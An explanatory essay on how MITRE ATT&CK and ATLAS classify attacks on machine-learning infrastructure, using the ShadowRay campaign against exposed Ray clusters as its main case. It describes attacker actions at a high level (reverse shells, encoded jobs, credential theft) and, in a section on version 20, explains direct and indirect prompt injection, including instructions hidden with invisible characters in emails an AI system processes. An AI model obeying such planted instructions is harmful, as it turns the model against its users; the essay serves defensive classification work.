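# Whether generic ATT&CK techniques adequately describe attacks on machine-learning workflows

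## What do ATT&CK techniques record, and what is a machine-learning workflow?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, started it in 2013 because attackers and defenders in an in-house project on detecting intruders in Windows networks needed a common vocabulary. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the content comes from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and some comes from research on new methods close to what attackers already do. Security teams use the entries to label alerts and look for gaps in their monitoring.

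MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20 of ATT&CK for Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud systems. Version 20 was released in October 2026. When attackers break into the systems an organisation uses to train and run machine-learning models, analysts often file the attack under a broad entry such as Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), which also covers attacks on mail servers, home routers and databases. Whether T1190 is enough to help someone defend a training cluster depends on what an ATT&CK entry contains.

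### The parts of an entry

In July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. They exploited two flaws that Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed. The attackers included a China-based ransomware group and two espionage groups, and the victims included banks, schools, energy companies and hospitals. MITRE's *SharePoint ToolShell Exploitation* (2025) lists 35 techniques and sub-techniques used in the campaign, and a few are enough to show how ATT&CK works.

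In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is how the attacker pursues it. The intruders' first tactic was Initial Access, getting into the network, which they did by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server (technique T1190). Their next was Persistence, keeping that access. For this they left a web shell on the server, a small script that lets an attacker send commands over ordinary web traffic.

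ATT&CK lists planting a web shell under a technique called Server Software Component, which has narrower entries called sub-techniques. Web Shell is sub-technique T1505.003. The same intruders also tampered with components of Microsoft's web server, which T1505.004 covers.

A procedure is one recorded instance of an attacker using a technique or sub-technique. One piece of an attacker's work often falls under several entries. The SharePoint intruders used a command shell to search the servers' configuration files, collected the cryptographic keys in them and saved the keys to a file to retrieve later. They could use those keys to forge tokens that the server would accept as genuine. MITRE correctly records parts of this episode under Automated Collection, Credentials In Files and Local Data Staging. A defender who read only one of these entries would miss part of what happened.

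Each entry also carries advice. A mitigation is a control that MITRE lists against a technique, and MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) has eight of them:

- isolating the application from the rest of the system
- placing a web application firewall in front of it
- restricting the server's outbound traffic
- closing off services that nobody meant to expose
- segmenting the network
- giving service accounts as few rights as possible
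- patching
- scanning for vulnerabilities

ATT&CK lists only two mitigations for Web Shell, and they address the behaviour much more directly. MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019) recommends disabling the scripting functions that web shells rely on and limiting which accounts can change the web directory.

ATT&CK has three further kinds of object for detection: detection strategies, analytics and data components. MITRE introduced the first two and reworked the third in version 18, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) dates to October 2025. A detection strategy is the general approach to detecting a technique. MITRE's *Analytics* defines an analytic as the platform-specific logic that carries out the strategy, so one strategy may have an analytic for Windows and another for containers. A data component is a kind of event that the analytic uses. For example, Process Creation is the event in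 which an operating system starts a new program, and MITRE's *Process Creation* (2021) lists the logs where defenders can find these events on each system.

In the data model of MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, each detection strategy belongs to exactly one technique. A behaviour therefore has to share a detection strategy with others unless it has its own entry in the catalogue. This constraint is central to much of the argument over how finely to divide the catalogue.

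The Windows analytic for T1190 fits the SharePoint case well. As set out in MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2025), the page for the detection strategy, a defender links four events in order:

1. Abnormal requests arrive at a public address.
2. Errors rise, or requests use unusual methods or paths.
3. The web server's own process starts a command shell or loads an unfamiliar module.
4. In some cases, the machine then opens a connection to the outside.

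The first two events come from the web server's log, which belongs to the data component Application Log Content. The third comes from records of process creation and module loading, and the fourth from records of network connections. Defenders set the thresholds, and MITRE's examples are more than five errors in five minutes and a 15-minute window for the whole chain. Defenders can also exempt programs that the server normally starts.

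### What T1190 covers

As currently worded, T1190 covers attempts to exploit a weakness in an internet-facing host or system to get into a network. MITRE writes that the weakness can be "a software bug, a temporary glitch, or a misconfiguration". The recorded procedures include attacks that used misconfigurations. The espionage group BackdoorDiplomacy got in through badly configured servers for Plesk, a web-hosting control panel, and a group called TeamPCP used misconfigurations in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code.

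In ATT&CK version 12.1, the weakness described in T1190 could be a bug, a glitch or "a design vulnerability", according to the text preserved in a mapping from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE. By version 14.1, the text in the Center's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* listed misconfiguration instead of design. The older mapping had already linked the exploitation of misconfigurations to T1190, which suggests that the new wording reflected existing practice. The change also removed the phrase that would fit most naturally when a product's designers had left out a login on purpose.

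T1190 is a broad entry. It applies to seven platforms, from Windows to network devices, and has no sub-techniques. Its procedures range from SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, to exploiting flaws in remote-access appliances. They also include the ShadowRay campaign against exposed Ray servers. The detection strategy for T1190 has seven analytics, compared with the one to three that MITRE describes as typical.

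The wording does require an internet-facing target, an attacker trying to gain entry, and a weakness to exploit. An employee who uses a valid login to copy a model file meets none of these conditions, so a defender would have to look for that behaviour elsewhere in the catalogue.

### ATLAS, the catalogue for AI systems

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), for attacks on AI. It uses the same format as ATT&CK, with tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and its identifiers begin with AML. If an ATLAS entry has a counterpart in ATT&CK, a reference field gives the ATT&CK identifier. In the 2026.07 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), 14 of the 16 tactics have such a link. The two without one are AI Model Access, which covers gaining some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model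 or poisoning the target. Some techniques also have links. For example, the entry for searching open technical databases for clues about a victim's AI refers to ATT&CK's T1596.

Two ATLAS labels, maturity and platform, matter especially for AI. A method's maturity is Feasible if it ought to work or has worked in research, Demonstrated if somebody has shown it in practice, and Realized if attackers have used it. For example, searching conference papers for a victim's methods is Feasible, while acquiring public AI artifacts is Realized. ATLAS can therefore include methods that no attacker is known to have tried. ATT&CK does this much less because it relies on incident reports. The platform label gives the kind of system at risk. ATT&CK's platform labels name operating systems and types of infrastructure, while those in ATLAS include Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI, as well as a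 general Enterprise label.

ATLAS also explicitly names components of machine-learning workflows. Under Lateral Movement, the goal of spreading from one system to the next, MITRE mentions model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as places an attacker may move to.

### One model's path through a workflow

A machine-learning workflow is the chain of systems that trains, records, stores and serves a model. Practitioners call running such a chain MLOps, after DevOps, the practice of automating how software gets from its developers into use. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) describes four stages, which are data collection, model development, deployment and monitoring, and an administrative layer beneath them that allocates computing power, roles and permissions. Products and set-ups vary. The example below uses common open-source tools and a model that a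 bank trains to flag suspicious card payments.

The bank's data scientist starts by submitting a job to Ray, an open-source system that spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. Ray is designed to run code sent to it over the network. To submit a job, the data scientist sends a command, usually with the files and software packages it needs, and Ray starts the necessary processes on whichever machines are free.

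The permission needed to run a job depends on the installation. Ray's developers long relied on the network around the cluster to control access, so anyone who could reach the job interface could use it. Newer releases can also require a token. The job runs with the rights of the Ray processes, which often include credentials for the bank's cloud storage.

Ray keeps the job's identifier, command, status and output on the cluster, where they are lost at shutdown unless the operators copy them elsewhere. Without a login, these records don't reliably identify who submitted the job. If the bank submits its jobs through Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, the Kubernetes audit log can identify the account that was used. The operating system can log a new Python process, as it would for any other job.

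While the job runs, the training code sends data to MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments. MLflow stores each execution of the training code as a run, with its settings, accuracy figures and artifacts. An artifact is a file that the workflow produces or uses, such as a model, dataset or configuration. The run's details go into a database, and the artifacts usually go into cloud storage. The actor in this step is normally a program working on the data scientist's behalf. An MLflow server may allow access to anyone who can connect to it, or it may require a login and check permissions for each experiment.

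An MLflow run is a weak audit record. It has a start time and a user name, but the client software fills in the user name, and someone with editing rights can change the run's tags afterwards. The server's access log and the storage provider's log are better evidence, although the storage log may show only MLflow's own account if the server passes files along for its users.

The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), often with the state needed to resume training after a crash. The job's service account writes the file automatically. It needs write access to the storage location and usually has read access too, so that it can resume from where it left off. Anyone else with read access can copy the model. Amazon's and Google's clouds can both log which account read or wrote each stored object, but customers have to turn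 on these logs for ordinary file storage. On a shared disk inside the bank, the only record may be the file's owner and the time it was last changed.

Finally, the model goes into service. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a set-up in which the model must first pass an approval gate that combines automated tests with human review. An engineer, or more often a deployment pipeline, then points a serving API at the approved version. A serving API is a program that loads a model into memory and answers requests over a network. In this example, the bank's payment system sends it transactions and receives scores.

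The pipeline needs permission to read the model file and to tell the server which model to load. The payment system needs permission only to send requests, typically with a key. The server's log will normally show when the server loaded a model, and the access log shows the time and outcome of each request. Many operators do not keep the content of the requests, because of its volume or sensitivity.

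The normal user doesn't exploit anything at any of these steps, and an attacker may not need to either. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force security team on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI, in which attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. On the bank's systems, a thief downloading a checkpoint can leave the same kind of log line as the job reading it. The only difference may be the account or address, and even those can match.

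### When a description is adequate

A description of an attack is adequate if it leads a defender to the right control and the right telemetry, meaning the logs and other signals that hold traces of the attack. A true description can still be inadequate. For example, "the attacker used a computer" is true of every intrusion in ATT&CK, but it doesn't help a defender choose a control or find the relevant telemetry.

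T1190 works well by this standard for the SharePoint servers. Its Windows analytic covers the web server's log and the processes that the server starts, where this sort of exploitation tends to show. Its mitigations include patching and, for the weeks when the patches were incomplete, keeping the server off the open internet. It is less clear how well T1190 works for the bank. If a stranger submits a job to the bank's Ray cluster, T1190 may apply, but the request can be well formed, Ray can accept it without an error, and the new process that follows is common on a training cluster.

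An ATT&CK entry should get credit for everything attached to it, including its detection strategy and mitigations, since a defender can use all of that. It should also be judged together with the other entries that describe the same attack. The SharePoint campaign needed 35 entries, so T1190 should not be faulted for omitting what another of them supplies. Telemetry counts as right only if a defender can use it to tell the attack from normal work, which may be impossible when a log is full of identical-looking jobs.

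The existing entries, taken together, are adequate if a defender who followed them would collect the log that records the attack, recognise the attack in it, and have a control in place that would stop it. This test applies separately to job submission, artifact tampering and checkpoint access. A new entry would add little more than a name if the existing ones already meet the test. If they don't, a better analytic under an existing entry could fill the gap as easily as a new technique.

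## How does ATT&CK decide how specific a technique should be?

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the catalogue's design and philosophy, sets out the rules MITRE staff use to decide when a behaviour deserves its own technique and what a technique should contain. Strom and colleagues revised the paper in March 2020, when MITRE was adding sub-techniques. They call the process "as much of an art as it is a science", so two analysts could apply the rules to the same attack and disagree.

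### Between kill chains and exploit databases

ATT&CK describes attacks at a level of detail between two other kinds of reference. The broader kind includes Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into stages, and Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into categories such as spoofing and tampering. Strom and colleagues consider these models useful for understanding what an attacker wants. But a defender who learns that an attacker has reached the exploitation stage still doesn't know what the attacker did, which log recorded it or which setting would have stopped it.

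Exploit databases are much more specific. Each record describes a flaw in one product, often with code that takes advantage of it. Defenders can scan for such flaws and patch them quickly, but Strom and colleagues think it is hard to build a wider defence around so many separate records. The records also leave out when an attacker would use a flaw and how difficult that would be. Malware databases also miss attacks that use legitimate software. An attacker on the bank's Ray cluster, for instance, might run everything through Ray and never install malware.

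An ATT&CK technique should be specific enough to connect an attacker's action with ways of detecting and stopping it, but general enough to cover more than one flaw in one product. A newly discovered flaw in Ray or MLflow is therefore not in itself a reason to add a technique. MITRE's catalogues of attack patterns (CAPEC) and software weaknesses (CWE) provide a fuller list of the ways to attack a program.

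### General techniques and their variants

By 2020, some ATT&CK techniques were very broad, while others described a single narrow behaviour. MITRE introduced sub-techniques partly to bring techniques to a similar level of detail, with more specific behaviours listed under them.

Strom and colleagues distinguish two levels of abstraction among techniques. Some techniques work much the same way on many platforms. Their example is Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), which needs only vulnerable software. Other techniques apply to many platforms but work differently on each. For these, their example is process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside a program that is already running.

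Sub-techniques suit process injection because attackers have to do different things on Windows and Linux. The authors doubt that it makes sense to divide techniques like T1190 by platform, and would instead keep the description general and refer readers elsewhere for details. T1190's lack of sub-techniques is consistent with that advice and may not be an oversight.

MITRE has since put some of this detail in analytics rather than in separate techniques. T1190 has seven analytics, with different advice for defenders of Windows, containers and network devices. However, MITRE divides them by type of infrastructure, not by application. A Ray server and a mail server that both run in containers therefore share an analytic, even though the Ray server is designed to run other people's code.

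Each sub-technique has exactly one parent and must be a form of the parent's behaviour. If a report has enough detail to identify the sub-technique, analysts record the procedure only under that sub-technique. Adding a sub-technique of T1190 for machine-learning servers would therefore move procedures such as ShadowRay out of the general entry.

### The six factors

When a new behaviour comes to MITRE's attention, analysts compare it with existing entries on six factors, as set out by Strom and colleagues:

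- **Objective:** what the attacker accomplishes
- **Actions:** how the attacker does it, including what sets the behaviour off
- **Use:** who does it, and whether different groups do it differently
- **Requirements:** the files, permissions, API calls and other components that the attacker needs or affects
- **Detection:** what a defender has to monitor to see it
- **Mitigations:** which controls work against it

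ATT&CK can classify the same action as different techniques depending on the attacker's objective. For example, it has separate entries for deleting files to hide an intrusion (indicator removal) and deleting files to deprive the victim of their data (data destruction).

The detection factor concerns whether a behaviour needs different monitoring. A behaviour can have an entry even if it is very hard to distinguish from normal work. For example, administrators often run ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, and so do intruders. Strom and colleagues think it may be enough to log such commands without raising an alert each time. Where detection isn't possible, they want the entry to make that clear. The difficulty of telling a malicious Ray job from a legitimate one would therefore not rule out an entry for job submission.

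MITRE also requires some evidence that attackers use the behaviour or are likely to. The best evidence is a public report of a real attack. MITRE accepts private reports if the method is publicly known, and circumstantial evidence of attacks that victims and investigators rarely disclose. It can accept a method with no known use by attackers, such as one that professional testers have published, if the method is useful enough that attackers will probably adopt it.

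MITRE relied on circumstantial evidence when it added techniques for containers, the isolated packages in which many organisations run their software. Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021) includes an account of the decision from Jen Burns, an engineer at MITRE. Most of the attacks reported to MITRE ended in cryptomining, the use of a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency. But several parties had evidence that attackers also collected and stole data through containers, and MITRE concluded that public reports understated this. Similarly, a shortage of public reports about stolen machine-learning models would not necessarily rule out an ATT&CK entry for model theft if somebody had evidence of it.

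After weighing the factors and the evidence, MITRE can create a new technique, add a sub-technique under an existing technique, or enlarge an existing entry to cover the behaviour. Strom and colleagues favour enlarging an entry if attackers carry out the new behaviour in essentially the same way as the one already covered and defenders counter it in the same way. They also ask whether defenders, and the testers who imitate attackers, would think of the new behaviour as separate, which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

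### Process injection and SQL injection

Strom and colleagues work through two cases, which came out differently.

In process injection, an attacker's program typically gets access to another program through the operating system, loads code into it and makes it run the code. This can hide the attacker's activity from defenders who look only for suspicious new programs, and it can give the code the other program's permissions. Some variants load a file from disk, while others work entirely in memory.

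The authors found that detecting process injection requires live information about running programs and how they interact. Related methods, such as placing a malicious program on disk and starting it, leave different traces. Process injection is difficult to prevent because legitimate software uses the same operating-system functions. Many attacker groups use it, and its variants have core features in common that distinguish it from other ways of hiding. ATT&CK therefore made it a technique with sub-techniques. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix, Explained*, Rees's study guide to version 20, lists 12 sub-techniques.

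SQL injection is also common, but ATT&CK has no separate entry for it. An attacker who gets database commands through a web form may be able to read or change records, or run code on the server.

ATT&CK's authors added SQL injection to T1190 as a technical detail because they took the attacker's purpose to be gaining access through an existing software flaw, which T1190 already covered. Attackers can phrase the malicious input in many ways, but defenders look for all of them in the web server's and database's logs, and secure programming prevents a large share of them. ATT&CK's authors therefore saw no need to describe these variants separately and left finer descriptions to CAPEC, CWE and similar references.

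They also considered SQL injection by attackers already inside a network. Defenders would need different evidence to detect it, including records of internal network traffic and of the tools the attacker had downloaded. But reports of such attacks were scarce, so they did not add an entry for it.

MITRE covers SQL injection under T1190. The entry's procedures list its use by groups such as APT28, APT39 and Axiom, along with two programs that automate it. A defender can therefore find out who has used the method, but doesn't get a detection strategy written specifically for it.

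### Does the same reasoning apply to Ray and MLflow?

There is a good argument for treating attacks on machine-learning tools the same way. If an attacker used a bug in MLflow to read files from a server on the open internet, they would be exploiting a flaw in one product to gain access, much as with SQL injection. A patch would fix the bug, and the server's log might show the unusual request. If every such product had its own technique, ATT&CK would start to resemble an exploit database. MITRE's treatment of ShadowRay fits this argument, since it lists the attack on exposed Ray servers as a T1190 procedure, as it does APT39's SQL injection.

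The analogy depends on the attacker exploiting a flaw. Strom and colleagues observed that SQL injection works only because of badly designed code and has no harmless use. They described process injection as a benign function that attackers misuse. Submitting jobs to Ray is more like process injection in this respect, because data scientists do it every day and Ray is designed to accept them.

One could reply that the flaw lies in the deployment. T1190 now covers misconfigurations, and leaving a job interface open to the internet could well count as one. This is a fair reason to use T1190 for how the attacker got in, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who is already inside the network or who submits a job with a stolen login.

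Even when the server is exposed, the SQL injection case is of limited help, because it compared only different forms of SQL injection and found that defenders could treat them alike. If all malicious Ray jobs looked alike, that would be a reason not to create several entries for Ray, but it wouldn't show that a malicious Ray job and a database flaw need the same log and the same control. The analogy is therefore much more convincing for ordinary bugs in MLflow or Ray than for attacks that use Ray's job interface as designed.

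### When MITRE created more specific entries

MITRE has repeatedly created separate entries for running code through a platform's own management functions. Several came from the container project, in which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense compared ATT&CK with a list of Kubernetes attack methods that Microsoft had already published.

Ante and Bajzek (2021), in *The evolution of a matrix*, explain that the Center preferred to use an existing technique if one fit. Microsoft's "Application vulnerability" became Exploit Public-Facing Application, and clearing a container's logs became Indicator Removal on Host. The Center placed Microsoft's "Exposed sensitive interfaces" under External Remote Services, which covers the use of services that accept connections from outside a network. It thus separated vulnerable applications from interfaces left open. The project left out CoreDNS poisoning,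 which interferes with how Kubernetes services find each other, because nobody had seen attackers use it.

Three of the new entries are particularly relevant to job submission. The first, MITRE's *Container Administration Command* (2021), covers commands that an attacker runs inside a container through a management service such as the Kubernetes API server. To detect this, defenders look for an unusual request to that service, such as one from an odd account or from an address outside the systems that normally manage the cluster, followed by an unexpected process in the container. Its recommended controls include requiring a login, limiting each user's role and making containers read-only.

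An attacker may instead start a new container. MITRE's *Deploy Container* (2021) tells defenders to check the image, the template from which the container starts, and the privileges the container receives. An image missing from the approved list is suspicious, and so is a container with access to sensitive files on its host. Kubernetes can also check the image after accepting the user's login but before starting the container. Unlike a login requirement, this check could stop a malicious container even if the attacker had a valid account.

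The same entry mentions Kubeflow, an open-source platform for running machine-learning workflows on Kubernetes, as one way to deploy a container. MITRE treated Kubeflow as another way to carry out an existing behaviour and did not create a technique for it. This is a precedent for adding Ray to an existing entry rather than creating a new one.

The third container behaviour became a sub-technique because ATT&CK already had a suitable parent technique, Scheduled Task/Job. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021) covers attackers who use Kubernetes to run containers at set times, and recommends letting only authorised administrators create such jobs. A defender would look for changes to the local schedule on a single Linux machine, but for a Kubernetes cluster, MITRE's *Detection of Malicious Kubernetes CronJob Scheduling* (2025) uses the API server's log of new scheduled jobs, records of the containers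 they start, and the network traffic that follows.

Cloud functions raised a similar problem. These are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, so the customer has no server of its own to monitor. MITRE's *Serverless Execution* (2022) recommends removing permission to create, change or run functions from anyone who doesn't need it. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Serverless Execution (T1648)* (2025) advises defenders to compare new or altered functions in the cloud provider's logs with unusual grants of permission, then watch what the functions do. The only procedure listed for the technique is that Pacu, a tool for testing the security of Amazon's cloud, can create malicious functions.

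MITRE has also created a technique around one vendor's product. VMware's ESXi runs several virtual machines on one computer and lets administrators start programs inside them. MITRE's *ESXi Administration Command* (2025) lists one attacker group, UNC3886, and one piece of malware as procedures. Defenders look for unusually frequent calls to ESXi's guest-management functions, or calls that come from unexpected accounts or outside business hours. The only mitigation is to restrict who may use those functions. An entry for Ray therefore could not be ruled out simply because Ray is one product or because only a few groups had attacked it.

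The last precedent concerns build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. An attacker may change a pipeline's instructions or submit code that the pipeline runs. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) recommends not running unreviewed code or, if it must be run, running it on isolated machines without access to secrets. Defenders look for suspicious text in proposed code changes, risky triggers and unusual use of the pipeline's credentials. In one recorded procedure, the group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications send requests to AI models.

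TeamPCP is also listed under T1190, for exploiting misconfigurations in GitHub Actions. Both entries can be right, since T1190 covers how an attacker gets into a network and Poisoned Pipeline Execution covers how the attacker gets code to run. All six of the more specific entries can fall under ATT&CK's Execution tactic, so they are better precedents for adding a Ray entry under Execution than for adding a sub-technique of T1190.

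The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has made a similar distinction in mapping ATT&CK to VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents. It links both *T1675 ESXi Administration Command* and *T1053.007 Container Orchestration Job* to "abuse of functionality", but it links T1190 to exploiting vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and to exploiting misconfigurations.

A separate entry doesn't prove that a behaviour needs its own detection, though. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* has a sub-technique for attackers who use container command-line tools and APIs. The sub-technique's analytic covers the same commands as the one for Container Administration Command and uses much the same signs, such as an unexpected user or machine. MITRE has evidently accepted some overlap, so these precedents are better evidence that the rules permit a separate entry than that they require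 one.

### The AI techniques in versions 19 and 20

MITRE added several AI-related techniques in 2026. Those in version 19, released in April, mainly concern attackers who use AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists a technique for querying public AI services, for example to research a target's staff. It also lists a technique for generating content, with one sub-technique for written material such as phishing emails and one for audio, images and video. This second technique also covers content that attackers produce without AI.

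Attacks on AI appeared only in passing. According to a new entry on hiding content with invisible text characters, some attackers use these characters for prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be hidden in an email that an AI system processes.

MITRE gave prompt injection its own entries in version 20. It counted 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 19, and version 20 has 227 and 479, a net increase of nine. Rees marks nine additions in the study guide, including Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under Execution.

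An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by giving the model malicious instructions, or indirectly, by putting them in a document, web page or other source that the model reads during its normal work. The six factors give some reasons to treat these as separate techniques. A direct attacker needs access to the model, whereas an indirect attacker needs only to place text where the model will find it. A defender would check the user's messages for direct injection and the material the model retrieved for indirect injection. But ATLAS, as MITRE reproduces it in D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive measures, treats both as forms of one technique. The same behaviour can therefore count as one technique or two, even within MITRE's own catalogues.

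Prompt injection is named after SQL injection because in both attacks a system treats input as instructions. But MITRE did not classify it under T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application). Programmers can usually prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but language models can't reliably separate the two. Similarity to SQL injection is therefore not enough to decide how to classify an attack.

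Five other additions in version 20 are Anti-Automation Evasion, its two sub-techniques, and one new sub-technique each under Stage Capabilities, which covers attackers' preparations before an attack, and Disable or Modify Tools, which covers interference with security tools. None of these five gives training or serving infrastructure a technique of its own. The only new techniques under Initial Access or Execution are the two prompt injections, so version 20 has no new Execution technique for submitting a job to a training cluster. The remaining two additions are techniques under later tactics, from Credential Access onwards, and the count alone doesn't rule out that one of them covers stealing or damaging a model.

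## How have ATT&CK and ATLAS described the attacks on Ray?

From September 2023 to March 2024, attackers ran their own programs, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, on Ray clusters that the owners had left open to the internet. Oligo Security found the campaign and named it ShadowRay. ATT&CK and ATLAS both have records of it that draw on the same research, so any differences between them probably come from the catalogues rather than the evidence.

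### What happened in ShadowRay

The attackers got in through the Jobs API, Ray's interface for submitting jobs, which had no login of its own. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that the API was reachable through Ray's dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, and that the dashboard accepted connections on every network interface by default. A machine with a public address and no firewall would therefore run code for anyone who found it.

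Ray's dashboard also lists past jobs, and the researchers found the attackers' jobs there. The oldest malicious job they reported ran on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the weakness became public. It opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands.

Other jobs read the file where Linux stores password hashes, the scrambled versions of users' passwords. The attackers also downloaded a script meant to give them full control of the machine, and none of the 59 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. They encoded some of their code to make it harder to recognise. One encoded job made the victim's machine look up an internet address that the attackers were watching, so they could tell that the job had worked and where the machine was.

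Cryptocurrency mining seems to have been the main purpose. Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, and most of those it reported already had miners or reverse shells on them. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo valued the machines and computing power at almost a billion dollars, which is an estimate of what the hardware was worth rather than what the attackers earned. A single machine could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent.

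The researchers found that the clusters held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Some were running live models for medical companies, video-analytics companies and universities, and on one the researchers could watch a model answer a user's query in real time.

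Oligo Security mostly described what an attacker could do with these credentials, such as copying databases, draining accounts or overwriting models. In the attackers' own jobs, it reported evidence of theft for only one kind of credential, password hashes. But somebody with a shell on a machine can read a token and leave little trace, so we can't infer much from the lack of evidence about whether other credentials were stolen.

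### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four in Ray 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, the missing check on the Jobs API.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is the entry for this fifth report in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. It was published on 28 November 2023 and is tagged "disputed", which means that the people who run the register take no side. It also includes Anyscale's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

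Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that whoever operates a cluster is responsible for isolating it. It accepted that the lack of authorisation was a shortcoming to fix in a later version, but said the work was complex and might break existing uses. This view has a lot of merit, because no patch could stop Ray from running submitted code without making it useless, and a firewall rule would have kept the ShadowRay attackers out.

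The main counterargument is that many users did not know they needed the firewall rule. Oligo Security pointed out that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on every interface. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the reported vulnerability.

The dispute also made the problem harder to find. Many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed entries, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities left this one out at first. The database had added it by November 2025, but there was still no fixed version to install. Operators can turn on a token check in Ray 2.52.0 and later.

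Even the type of weakness is unclear. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to MITRE's record and classified the weakness as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes one server send requests to another. That classification fits ShadowRay poorly, because the attackers sent their jobs straight to Ray.

The dispute barely affects whether Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) applies, since that entry covers both bugs and misconfigurations. If the researchers are right, the attackers exploited a flaw in Ray, and if Anyscale is right, they exploited clusters that the owners had misconfigured.

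The distinction between a flaw and a misconfiguration matters more to the defender, because people normally patch a flaw but fix a misconfiguration by changing the configuration. In T1190's list of procedures, MITRE writes only that the attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022 on publicly exposed Ray servers. A defender who read that and looked for a patch would not have found one. On the separate page for the campaign, MITRE does explain that the vulnerability is unpatched and disputed.

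### The two records side by side

The ATT&CK record, MITRE's *ShadowRay* (December 2024), is campaign C0045. It lists ten techniques and sub-techniques, all sourced to a single report. The ATLAS record, case AML.CS0023, has seven steps. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS case, credits the discovery to researchers at Oligo.

The table arranges both records by event and compares them with the original findings.

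| Event | ATT&CK campaign C0045 | ATLAS case AML.CS0023 | What Oligo Security reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exposed clusters | No entry | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Many clusters open to the internet |
| Getting in through the Jobs API | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Attackers' jobs in the job history |
| Running code and opening shells | Python (T1059.006); Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) | No entry | Reverse shells, some still active |
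| Hiding the code | Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013) | No entry | Encoded jobs |
| Learning the machine's address | System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | No entry | Lookups of an address the attackers watched |
| Gaining full control | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | No entry | Attackers downloaded a script for this |
| Stealing password hashes | /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | No entry | Attackers' jobs read the file |
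| Taking tokens and keys | No entry | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Many exposed, with no direct evidence of theft |
| Collecting models and data | No entry | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Live workloads exposed, with no direct evidence of theft |
| Sending data out | No entry | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Reverse shells that could have carried it |
| Replacing models | No entry | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Tokens that would have allowed it |
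| Mining | Tool (T1588.002); Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105); Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Several kinds of miner |

Exploit Public-Facing Application is the only technique in both records. Both also cover the mining, but ATT&CK has entries for acquiring the mining software, copying it to the cluster and using the victim's processors, while ATLAS has one for the money the victim loses.

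Most of the ATT&CK list covers what the attackers did on the machines, and it would be much the same if they had broken into a mail server. It has no entry for the exposed tokens, the models or the training data. The closest is a remark under T1190 that the attackers exploited Ray servers "to expose sensitive data". These omissions are consistent with ATT&CK's reliance on incident reports, since nobody had shown that the attackers took a model. But a defender who used only this list might remove the miner and never replace the Hugging Face token.

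The ATLAS list, by contrast, covers what was at stake in a machine-learning system but has no step under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. It leaves out the encoded code, the attempt to gain full control and the theft of password hashes, which are among the best-documented parts of the campaign. MITRE mentions the reverse shells only in its description of the exfiltration step.

MITRE describes all seven ATLAS steps as things attackers can or could do. In four of them, it adds something the researchers observed or found: production workloads, exposed credentials, reverse shells and miners. Only the reverse shells and miners are traces of an attacker, since the workloads and credentials were already there for an attacker to take.

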